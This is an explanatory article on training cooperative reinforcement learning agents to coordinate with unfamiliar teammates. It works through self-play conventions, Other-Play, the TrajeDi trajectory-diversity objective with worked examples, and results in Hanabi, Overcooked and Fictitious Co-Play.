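# Training cooperative reinforcement learning agents to work with unseen teammates: trajectory diversity and the assumption that all training tasks stay available

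## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and share a single reward. Two robots carrying a crate together face this kind of problem, and so do two players of a cooperative card game. Designers usually train such a team by letting its members practise with each other for many rounds. The resulting teams can be excellent, but their members often do badly when paired with a person or with an agent from another training run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day although nobody trained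 them together.

Agents trained against copies of themselves had already become superhuman at chess, Go and poker, so it was not obvious that this kind of training would fail with unfamiliar teammates. In competitive games like these, an opponent's mistakes can't leave the agent with less than it planned for, but in cooperative games a partner's mistakes can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and takes the branch that guarantees 3 points, then gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent assumes a perfect partner and takes the branch that should earn the team 8 points, but when the human partner makes a mistake, the team gets 1, the worst result available.

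### Terms and notation

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation or history of observations. An episode is one complete play of the game, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in that episode. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

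The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It specifies the agents, the possible states, the probability of starting in each state, the actions available to each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, a rule for what each agent observes, and one reward function for the whole team. Each agent sees only part of the state and must choose its actions based on its own past observations and actions.

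For two agents, J(a, b) is the expected return when policy a plays with policy b. A training run normally produces one policy for each role, so run A produces A₁ and A₂, and run B produces B₁ and B₂. Self-play trains and scores agents with partners from the same run, so run A tries to maximise J(A₁, A₂). Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score of a training algorithm as the expected value of ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] over independent runs, so each run fills each role once.

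A best response to a policy b is a policy a that maximizes J(a, b). A best response to a population of partners b₁, …, bₙ maximizes the average of J(a, bᵢ) over those partners. The ego agent is the agent that a designer trains to work with strangers. A partner, or teammate, shares the ego agent's goal, but the designer does not control it at test time.

### Two levers

The smallest game that shows the problem has two players and two levers, left and right. The players pull at the same moment, without talking. If they pull the same lever the team gets 1 point, and otherwise nothing:

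J(left, left) = J(right, right) = 1, and J(left, right) = J(right, left) = 0.

Suppose runs A and B each train a pair from scratch. At first the players pull levers at random. By chance, one lever earns a reward slightly more often, so both players pull it more, which makes it earn a reward more often still. Each pair soon scores 1 in every episode. Nothing in the game favours left over right, so each run settles on left with probability ½, independently of the other run. If a player from A is then paired with a player from B, their levers match with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. The expected cross-play return is therefore ½, although both pairs have perfect self-play scores.

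That average is taken over pairings, each of which scores either 1 every time or 0 every time. With k equally good levers, the expected score falls to 1/k. More self-play will not help, because it only rewards agents for scoring well with their training partners, and both pairs already do that optimally. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which robots avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Robots from different training runs crash half the time.

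An arbitrary shared habit of this kind, which works only if both partners follow it, is a convention.

### The usual test environments

Researchers study the problem in games with far more room for conventions than two levers allow. Five come up again and again:

- Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour and rank in order to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points.
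- Overcooked puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. In the version that Carroll and colleagues built, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points.
- Level-Based Foraging sends agents across a grid to collect food. Agents and food items have numerical levels, and agents can pick up an item only if their combined level is high enough, so some items need two or more agents at once.
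- Predator-Prey asks a team of predators to catch prey that moves about the same space, often prey that no predator can catch alone.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) stages small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view and the team must beat an enemy force run by the computer. A later version, SMACv2, has more randomness and hides more from the agents.

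In Hanabi, conventions can badly hurt play between strangers. Hints are scarce, so a self-play pair gains by giving them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with one strong self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one bad pairing, an agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner responded as if it meant "play your second card".

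### Unfamiliar states

Agents trained together can fail with a new partner even when their conventions don't conflict, because the partner can lead them into unfamiliar states. The probability of a trajectory is the product of how likely the environment is to produce those states given the actions and how likely the two policies are to choose those actions. Changing one policy therefore changes the whole distribution of trajectories. According to *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021), self-play agents control their own trajectory distribution during training, and each policy typically performs well only on that distribution. A new partner who walks round the other side of the kitchen, or leaves a plate on an unusual counter, creates states in which the ego agent has hardly any experience.

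In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. Each press lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button Alice chose, Bob can tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so he could guess correctly with any Alice. Ten separately trained pairs nevertheless failed in cross-play, because each Bob had seen only the few bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained as a best response to an Alice who presses buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

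They then looked for the same effect in Overcooked, where both players see the whole kitchen. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play, and ten more whose episodes began from a variety of mid-game states. To collect those states, they repeatedly paired the second ten with each other, saved every tenth state, and went back to training each agent with itself only. No two runs ever learned together, so they had no chance to build a shared convention. The average scores in the five standard kitchens were:

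| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states, rather than incompatible strategies, explains most failures in Overcooked. That looks right for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrinks from 61 points to 8. The evidence is less clear for Coordination Ring. The cross-play score doubles, but the self-play score also rises and 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain, so something else may be causing failures there. The procedure is also more useful for diagnosing failures than for fixing them, because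 it needs the other runs' policies, which a designer preparing for real strangers would not have.

The new benchmark OvercookedV2 shows the opposite case. In one layout, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, which slightly lowers their score, or avoid the deduction by signalling in a private code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on a counter. Self-play pairs adopt such codes and score 154 together but −55 in cross-play, where serving the wrong dish brings a penalty. Training from varied starting states raises the cross-play score only to −17, because experience with unusual kitchens doesn't teach a cook what a stranger's signals mean.

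Agents can fail with strangers because they rely on a familiar partner's timing, a problem somewhere between a convention and a gap in experience. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) describes a simulated robot that learns to receive objects from a partner. Both earn the same reward, so self-play removes every unnecessary delay, and the receiver learns to rely on one start time. Training with a partner whose start time the receiver could not predict fixed most of the problem. Tests with earlier snapshots of the partner, or with partners from sibling runs, overstated the receiver's robustness threefold because those partners shared its timing. The study used only two training seeds.

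Agents trained by self-play sometimes do work well with strangers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that driving agents from five separate runs did almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. The first two kitchens in the table show the same pattern, which Gessler and colleagues attribute to there being few high-scoring ways to play. Driving may be similar, since the road determines much of what a car should do.

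### What partners may agree on beforehand

Three research problems deal with unfamiliar partners, and they differ in what the two sides may agree on in advance and whether they get to practise.

In zero-shot coordination, the designers of two agents may agree on a training method before they know what the game will be. Each designer then trains agents alone, keeps one and discards the rest. The two remaining agents play a scored episode together with no practice and no further learning. The aim is to rule out private codes, though it has proved difficult to state precisely what "agree on a method" permits. A zero-shot agent may still respond to what it sees within the episode. Ni and colleagues use a 16-round guessing game in which Alice signals a number from 1 to 4 with one of four letters, and Bob sees the true number after each round. If Bob can remember earlier rounds, he can work out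 an unfamiliar Alice's code even though his policy is fixed.

Few-shot coordination allows an agent some practice with a new partner. In *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) let their Hanabi agent play a few games with the new partner and update its policy before scoring begins.

Ad hoc teamwork, the older problem, dates from 2010. One agent joins teammates without any prior agreement on how they will work together, and it typically learns about their habits and abilities as they work. The teammates need not have prepared to work with strangers.

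To see the difference, suppose there is a third lever that gives a reward of 0.9 when both players pull it, while left and right still give 1. Two designers preparing for zero-shot coordination should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and 0.9 beats the ½ they can expect from guessing between left and right. An ad hoc agent that joins a self-play partner should never pull it. Self-play pairs always settle on a lever that gives 1, so the agent would get nothing from the 0.9 lever but can expect ½ from guessing between the other two. Treutlein and colleagues make this point with a ten-lever version. The best policy for meeting strangers therefore depends on who the strangers are assumed to be.

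### Two meanings of "task"

Papers on agents that learn a series of tasks use the word "task" in two ways. Nekoei and colleagues treat each partner as a task, so the agent trains with one partner after another while the rules of Hanabi stay the same. *One by One, Continual Coordinating with Humans via Hyper-Teammate Identification* (Guan et al., 2024) also introduces teammates, simulated or human, one at a time. In *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (Yao et al., 2025), each task is a new scenario in SMAC or Level-Based Foraging, and the agents' observations and available actions can both change.

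Agents that can work with new partners may still fail in new environments, and vice versa. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested the two changes separately in a game where both agents must reach the same one of two goals. Agents trained with one placement of the goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. Self-play agents trained on many placements coped with new ones, but their scores fell when the partner was new. When both the partner and the placement were new, these self-play agents earned about half as much as an agent trained with both varied partners and varied placements. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also counted more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, almost all of which vary only the partner.

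### Other-Play and its limits

The first general remedy for clashing conventions was Other-Play, by Hu and colleagues. It uses a game's symmetries, which are relabellings of the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping the names "left" and "right" is a symmetry of the lever game, and shuffling the five colours is a symmetry of Hanabi. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random symmetry and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy relabelled by φ. In practice, each agent sees every training episode under its own random relabelling. If a pair starts to use "blue" as a code, the next episode's relabelling scrambles it, so only behaviour that works under any relabelling keeps earning reward. With three levers, agents trained with Other-Play choose the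 one with a reward of 0.9.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of those twelve-agent groups from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed their self-play score. Agents also trained to predict whether a card is playable scored 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Some private codes survived because shuffling the colours doesn't stop a pair from using a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", as one agent did.

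Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The human teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample was small, but the self-play agent was a strong baseline, averaging 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its success with such similar agents was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

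Other-Play needs a game that has symmetries and a designer who knows them. Hu and colleagues assume that the symmetries are given with the game, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them in a given environment is computationally hard. In Overcooked, the symmetries also change from one kitchen to the next. Even a complete list of symmetries may not be enough. With only the two original levers, every policy scores ½ under the Other-Play objective, so training cannot improve the score. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a game where two players must pick the same one of five cards. Many differences between partners, such as whether they hand over a cup at once or wait two seconds, are not symmetries, so relabelling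 cannot turn one partner into the other.

Symmetries are not always present or known. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in a shorter paper also titled *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, instead propose generating partners that play the game well in different ways and training the ego agent as a best response to all of them. This approach depends on how much the partners differ, so the paper's method, TrajeDi, is designed to measure and increase that difference.

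## How trajectory diversity generates training partners

Lupu and colleagues train n partner policies and the ego agent together, and they add a term to the training objective that pushes the partners to behave differently. They call this term TrajeDi, though later papers also use the name for the whole procedure. The partner policies substitute for a complete list of the good ways to play a game, which nobody has for any sizeable game. With such a list, preparing for unseen partners would be fairly simple. The designer could train the ego agent as a best response to the largest group of listed policies that one agent can serve, so that it would suit as many potential partners as possible.

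### The population loss

Training minimises a single number, the loss, which depends on all n + 1 policies at once:

L(BR, π₁, …, πₙ) = −[ Σᵢ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) + Σᵢ J(BR, πᵢ) + J(BR, BR) + α · JSD_γ(π₁, …, πₙ) ]

BR, short for best response, is the ego agent's policy, and π₁ to πₙ are the partners. Each of these policies covers every role in the game, so it can play a whole episode with a copy of itself. Because of the minus sign, minimising L means making the sum in the brackets as large as possible. The sum has four parts:

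- Σᵢ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) is the partners' self-play return. It keeps them competent. Without it, the easiest way for partners to differ would be to play badly, with one cook standing still and another walking in circles.
- Σᵢ J(BR, πᵢ) is the ego agent's return with each partner. It trains the ego agent, and it also affects the partners, since each of them can raise the total by moving towards a policy that the ego agent can work with.
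- J(BR, BR) is the ego agent's return with a copy of itself. In zero-shot coordination the stranger is an ego agent that another designer trained by the same method, so the ego agent should at least get on with its own kind.
- α · JSD_γ is the diversity of the n partners, multiplied by a weight α that the designer sets by hand. The ego agent has no part in it.

The second term favours partners that share a good response, while the fourth favours partners that differ from each other. The method searches for partners that meet both conditions, so they are not a neutral sample of the unseen teammates an agent might meet.

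Estimating the loss for n partners takes 2n + 1 kinds of episode: n in which a partner plays with itself, n in which a partner plays with the ego agent, and one in which the ego agent plays with itself. The diversity term can reuse the partners' self-play episodes, but it needs the probability of each partner's actions under every other partner's policy, so its computation grows with n². All the partners also have to stay available until training ends, which is impossible if they arrive one at a time.

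In the lever game, this loss can't ensure that ego agents from separate training runs choose the same lever. Suppose there are two partners and two levers that each give 1 point. If both partners and the ego agent pull left, the five return terms add up to 5 and the diversity is zero. If one partner pulls left and the other right, the ego agent can match only one of them, so the returns add up to 4 and the diversity term adds 0.69α. The weight α decides which arrangement scores better, but in both of them the ego agent ends up on left or right by chance, so two ego agents from separate runs match only half the time. Adding a third lever worth 0.9 doesn't help, because the returns would add up to only 4.5 if everyone pulled it, whereas Other-Play picks that lever every time.

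TrajeDi can therefore help only when one good solution works with more partners than the others. Lupu and colleagues present it as a complement to Other-Play because Other-Play relies on known symmetries, while TrajeDi relies on how the good policies relate to each other. They expected to use the two together in more complex games.

### Why compare trajectories

Earlier work on diversity in reinforcement learning compared policies state by state, or by how often they reached each state or took each action there. Lupu and colleagues consider these measures inadequate when teammates see only part of the state, because a good policy must then depend on the whole history of observations.

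Comparing policies by their average behaviour in each state can miss differences that matter to a teammate. For example, an agent might press one of two buttons, left or right, and then press one again without observing anything new in between. Policy A picks the first button at random and then repeats it, while policy B picks the first at random and then switches. Both press left half the time at each step, so their average behaviour in each state is the same. But A produces only left-left and right-right, and B only left-right and right-left, so comparing whole trajectories separates them completely. A teammate who has to match the second press must respond to A and B in opposite ways.

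Later work has still used the simpler approach. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) adds a bonus at each step that increases with how much the population's action probabilities differ in the current state. This takes little compute, is easy to optimise, and makes sense where the current state contains everything that matters. In the button example, the bonus would be zero because the state is the same at both steps.

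### From the Jensen–Shannon divergence to TrajeDi

The starting point is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far several probability distributions lie from their average. For n policies that produce distributions P₁, …, Pₙ over trajectories τ, it is

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ Pᵢ(τ) · log[ Pᵢ(τ) / P̄(τ) ],

where P̄ is the average of the n distributions. It is 0 when all the policies produce the same trajectories equally often. It reaches its maximum, log n, when no trajectory could come from more than one policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two policies is log 2, about 0.693 nats. Another way to read the number is as the amount that someone who watches one episode learns, on average, about which of the n policies was playing.

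The environment contributes the same factor to a trajectory's probability under every policy, so this factor cancels in the ratio Pᵢ/P̄. The logarithm then contains only action probabilities, so a program can compute it without a model of the environment.

The sum over all trajectories is a bigger obstacle. According to *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022), a Hanabi player with five cards has 20 possible actions at each turn, so ten turns allow up to 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) action sequences. A program can instead sample episodes from each policy and average the logarithm over them. In each sampled episode, the logarithm acts as an extra reward that is positive when the policy that played was more likely than the average policy to take those actions, and negative when it was less likely.

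The plain divergence has a weakness in long games. Many games have huge numbers of optimal policies that are nearly identical. A population of these could reach the maximum by differing in one irrelevant action out of hundreds. Lupu and colleagues deal with this by comparing policies around each step in turn, and letting actions count for less the further they are from that step. For policy πᵢ and step t, they define a local action kernel:

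δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = ∏ₜ′ [ πᵢ(aₜ′ | sₜ′) ]^(γ^|t − t′|)

The product runs over every step t′ of the trajectory. The action at step t has exponent 1, the actions one step away have exponent γ, those two steps away have γ², and so on. A probability raised to a power close to 0 is close to 1, so it hardly affects the product. Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the discount on rewards. For agents that act on histories, s stands for everything the agent has observed so far.

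The TrajeDi objective averages the comparison over all T steps:

JSD_γ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) · (1/T) Σₜ log[ δᵢ,ₜ(τ) / δ̄ₜ(τ) ],

where δ̄ₜ is the average of the n policies' kernels. When γ = 1, every exponent is 1, the kernel is the same at every step, and the formula reduces to the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole trajectories. When γ = 0, only the action at step t survives, so the formula compares single actions and averages the results.

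Suppose two policies play a game of ten steps with two actions at each, and behave identically except at the fifth step, where the first goes left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Averaged over the two policies, each action at that step has probability 0.5. In episodes played by the first policy, the logarithm is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nine times out of ten and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 the rest of the time. Its average is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368, and the second policy gives the same average by symmetry.

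At γ = 1 all ten steps give 0.368, because each kernel includes every action, so the divergence is 0.368 nats. At γ = 0 only the fifth step gives anything, and dividing by ten leaves 0.037. The table adds an intermediate γ, and policies that are more certain of their choice at the fifth step:

| Probability of left at step five | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.166 | 0.368 |
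| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.341 | 0.637 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.069 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

As the top row shows, when the discount γ is low, one differing action adds little to the score, so partners have to differ at many steps to score well. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) gives the ability to adjust γ as the reason for choosing TrajeDi as a baseline, since other methods fix their measure at one extreme or the other, and both have drawbacks.

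Intermediate values of γ give less weight to differences at the first and last steps, because those steps have fewer neighbours. If the policies in the top row differed at either of those steps instead of the fifth, the figure at γ = 0.5 would be 0.105 instead of 0.166. A difference in opening moves would therefore count for over a third less than the same difference in mid-game, regardless of its importance for the team.

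The discount has no effect in the bottom row, because a probability of 0 stays 0 when raised to any positive power. For two deterministic policies, every γ above 0 therefore gives the maximum, log 2. This matters because the objective favours predictable partners. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) rewrites the γ = 1 version in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. The divergence is the entropy of the whole population's trajectories minus the average entropy of each policy's own. A population thus scores well when its members together produce a wide range of trajectories but each member is predictable. Training on this objective pushes the partners towards the bottom row, where a trivial difference scores as high as a large one. Exploration during training would normally keep them from reaching that row, but even in the middle row,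 a difference in a single action at γ = 0.5 scores twice as high as in the top row.

Whether training partners should be predictable is also debatable, since human cooks do not take the same route every time. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* instead proposes a method that encourages variety within each partner as well as between partners.

### The ten-by-ten matrix game

Lupu and colleagues first tested the full loss on a one-step game. One player picks one of ten rows, the other picks one of ten columns without seeing the first player's choice, and both receive the number where the row and column meet. Rows 1 and 2 both give 1 point with column 1 and nothing with any other column. Rows 3 to 10 each give 1 point with the column of the same number and 0.02 with the columns on either side, except column 2, which never gives anything.

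Ten combinations give the full point, and any of them is optimal in self-play. Suppose each training run picks one of the ten at random, and we pair a row player from one run with a column player from another. The row player plays row 1 or 2 with probability 0.2, and the column player plays column 1 with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.04 to the expected score. Each of the eight diagonal combinations occurs with probability 0.01, which contributes 0.08. Near misses add 0.003. The expected cross-play score is therefore about 0.12, compared with a self-play score of 1.

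Column 1 is the only choice that earns a full point with two different partners. Every other row or column holds at most one 1. The population loss turns this into an advantage, as the totals for two partners show:

| What the two partners play | Sum of the five return terms | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Both play row 3, column 3 | 5 | 0 |
| One plays row 3, column 3; the other row 7, column 7 | 4 | log 2 |
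| One plays row 1, column 1; the other row 2, column 1 | 5 | log 2 |

Without the diversity term, the first and third arrangements tie with each other and with nine others in which all the policies are identical. With any positive α, the third is best. The ego agent then plays column 1 in one role and row 1 or 2 in the other, and any two such agents score 1 together.

Lupu and colleagues used the diversity term, TrajeDi, to train 50 populations of two partners, with one ego agent per population. They also trained 50 ego agents on populations without the term and 50 individual agents in plain self-play. All three groups reached the optimal self-play score, but the TrajeDi group got there fastest, which they attribute to a richer reward signal and better exploration. In cross-play, the TrajeDi agents scored exactly as well as in self-play. The other two groups scored only slightly above chance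 and did not differ significantly, so training with a population gave no clear benefit over plain self-play without the diversity term.

The 0.02 payoffs explain only part of the comparison groups' failure, although the paper attributes the failure to them because they lead learners away from column 1. Against a column player who chooses at random, rows 4 to 9 earn slightly more than rows 1 and 2 (0.104 against 0.1). But against a random row player, column 1 earns 0.2 and no other column earns more than 0.104, so the column player has a much stronger incentive to choose column 1. Lucky early rewards or uneven starting policies probably contributed more to the failure.

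This game was built to suit the mechanism it demonstrates, and it does so clearly. The best arrangement has both the highest return and the highest diversity, so the game doesn't test how to set α when the two conflict. γ has no effect because each episode has only one action. Other-Play should also solve the game. Swapping rows 1 and 2 leaves the payoffs unchanged, and so does reversing the order of rows 3 to 10 together with columns 3 to 10. Under random relabelling by these two symmetries, column 1 still earns 1, while no diagonal combination earns more than 0.51. TrajeDi's advantage here is that the designer doesn't have to notice the symmetries.

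### Trees and Hanabi

A conference poster by Lupu and colleagues lists a second small experiment, on tree-shaped decision problems, but gives no scores for it. Trees are a natural test for γ because each action leads to a new branch and branches never rejoin. A tree with ten two-way choices has 1,024 end points. Two deterministic policies that diverge at the last choice reach neighbouring end points, while two that diverge at the first share nothing after that. With γ = 1, both pairs score the maximum, log 2. With γ = 0, the pair that diverges at the last choice scores a tenth of that, which seems right for policies that differ in only one of ten choices.

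For the pair that parts at the start, though, the γ = 0 figure depends on what each policy would do in the half of the tree it never enters, because the formula compares the policies on the states that either of them visits. The pair still scores a tenth of log 2 if the second policy would copy the first one's later choices there, but the full log 2 if it would make the opposite choices. Those choices never occur in the second policy's own episodes, so they do not lower its self-play return. A low γ can therefore reward differences that no teammate will see. It may even encourage bad play in unfamiliar states, although the term that pairs each partner with the ego agent gives some protection when the ego agent leads the partner into those states.

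The poster also shows a corridor task with three optimal self-play policies, only one of which works well with unfamiliar partners. The task has the same structure as the matrix game, but it takes place over several steps.

Hanabi was the test at scale. The pool of partners consisted of agents trained with Other-Play. The poster gives these average scores out of 25:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
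|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 ± 0.02 | 23.65 ± 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Best response to a pool of Other-Play agents | 24.17 ± 0.04 | 23.66 ± 0.07 | 0.51 |
| The same, with TrajeDi | 24.22 ± 0.01 | 24.09 ± 0.02 | 0.13 |

The second row shows that, as in the matrix game, training against a pool without diversity regularisation made little difference. It improved cross-play by 0.01, well within the margins of error. One plausible reason is that Other-Play agents from separate runs already coordinated well, so a pool of them offered little that a single one didn't. TrajeDi raised the cross-play score by 0.43 over the unregularised pool, several times the margins of error, and hardly changed self-play. The gap between self-play and cross-play was almost four fifths smaller than for individual agents.

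The ordering agrees with the abstract of the full conference paper, in which Lupu and colleagues report better cross-play than both independently trained agents and best responses to unregularised populations. The poster doesn't give the number of partners in the pool or the compute used for training, so it is hard to judge whether the extra points justified the extra training. If the pool had ten partners, for instance, the full loss would need 21 kinds of episode where an individual agent needs one.

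The absolute improvement is small because Other-Play had already closed most of the gap that ordinary self-play leaves in this game. The result is good evidence that diversity adds something to Other-Play in Hanabi, but no evidence that diversity could replace it.

A high cross-play score shows that the method gives consistent results from run to run, which is what zero-shot coordination requires. It doesn't show that the agents would do well with people or with agents trained another way, and neither the matrix game nor the poster's Hanabi table includes such partners. Lupu and colleagues give rescue robots and self-driving cars as reasons for studying the problem, but those would have to work with people who never agreed on a training method.

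### What the objective takes for granted

The designer has to choose the number of partners in advance, and the right number depends on the game. In the matrix game two partners are ideal, because exactly two rows work with column 1. A third partner would have to copy one of the first two or play on the diagonal, where an ego agent playing column 1 earns nothing with it. Copying keeps the return terms at their maximum of 7, with a diversity of 0.64. Playing on the diagonal gives 6, with a diversity of log 3, or 1.10. Once α is above about 2.2, the diagonal partner gives the better loss. The ego agent still does best with column 1, so the only harm in this game is the time it spends training with a partner it can't help. In a game with less regular payoffs, many such partners could keep it from learning the best general policy.

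Another difficulty in choosing α is that it converts nats into points. In Hanabi with α = 1, turning two identical partners into completely different ones adds 0.69 to a sum of five scores that could total 125. In the matrix game, the same change is worth more than half a point in a sum of 5. A designer who doubles all the rewards in a game has to double α to get the same population.

The number of partners also changes the balance between diversity and return. If one of two identical partners starts to behave completely differently, diversity rises by 0.69 nats. If one of ten does so, diversity rises by only 0.33 nats, but any return that partner loses counts just as much. A diversity weight tuned on a small population can therefore leave the partners in a large one too similar. It would help to know how varied a finished population is, but *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and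 colleagues, 2023) remarks that papers that add a diversity term or save old versions of an agent often don't report how much diversity they achieved. All four creators of TrajeDi wrote it with two other co-authors, and it includes their own earlier work among those papers.

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on the loss without changing it and adds variety through reward shaping, the practice of adding smaller rewards along the way in games where reward is rare. The method trains one TrajeDi population for each of several sets of these extra rewards, then combines the ego agent from each population into a single agent that plays whichever action most of them choose. To separate the effect of varied rewards from the effect of voting, the paper compares this agent with an equally large group of ordinary TrajeDi agents that all trained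 on the same rewards. The design implies that partners with different priorities may differ in ways that pushing trajectories apart doesn't reliably produce.

The riskiest assumption is that partners with different trajectories also differ in ways that matter for training. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* gives the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at some moment in each episode. A population of these robots can produce any number of distinct trajectories by changing the moment, even if they all walk the same way. The problem is worse for teams, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents. It also occurs in Hanabi, where a player who holds two cards that everyone knows to be useless can discard either. If one partner always discards the older card and another always discards the newer, their trajectories soon differ in every game,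 but the ego agent can treat both partners the same way.

The diversity term can also give too little weight to a difference that matters. Two partners might agree on everything except the meaning of one hint that comes up once a game, and that hint might decide whether the team plays the right card or loses a life. Lowering γ makes both the discarded card and the hint count for less. The diversity term doesn't depend on the reward, so it can't distinguish the two. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes this its main objection to statistical measures of diversity, using the example of cooks who take different routes through the kitchen to do the same job.

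## Other ways to choose a varied set of partners

TrajeDi may produce cooks who differ only in the routes they take. Designers worried about this can instead leave the variety to chance, reward partners for being unpredictable, give them unusual goals, block off parts of the game, or look for partners who can't work with each other's teammates. Each method prepares the ego agent for a different set of unfamiliar teammates.

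### Random seeds and half-trained partners

The simplest option has no diversity term. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains 32 agents in ordinary self-play with different random seeds. It saves a copy of each agent before training, when the agent reaches half its final reward, and at the end of training. The ego agent then trains as a best response to all 96 copies, which no longer learn. The different seeds lead to different conventions, and the earlier copies serve as weaker partners without extra training.

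The older copies turned out to matter a great deal. Strouse and colleagues trained versions of FCP without them, and also tried varying the size and memory of the partners' neural networks instead. The average numbers of soups delivered per episode, over five kitchens, were:

| Test partner | FCP | No older copies | No older copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
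| Unseen self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The bottom row is expected, since FCP trains with untrained agents. The top row is more informative because training with older copies more than doubled the score, even though none of these ego agents had trained with the imitation of human players. This is plausibly because clumsy partners leave the kitchen in unusual states, which would fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar states cause many failures in Overcooked. Adding varied networks to the full method brought no further benefit.

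Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with an FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with any other kind of agent (p < 0.001), and the participants preferred FCP to all the alternatives. FCP used no human data, yet it did better with people than an agent trained with an imitation of human players. However, that imitation was weak because it was built from half of a dataset with only five recorded games per kitchen, and more data might have changed the result. In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent divided its cooking between them about as evenly as people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

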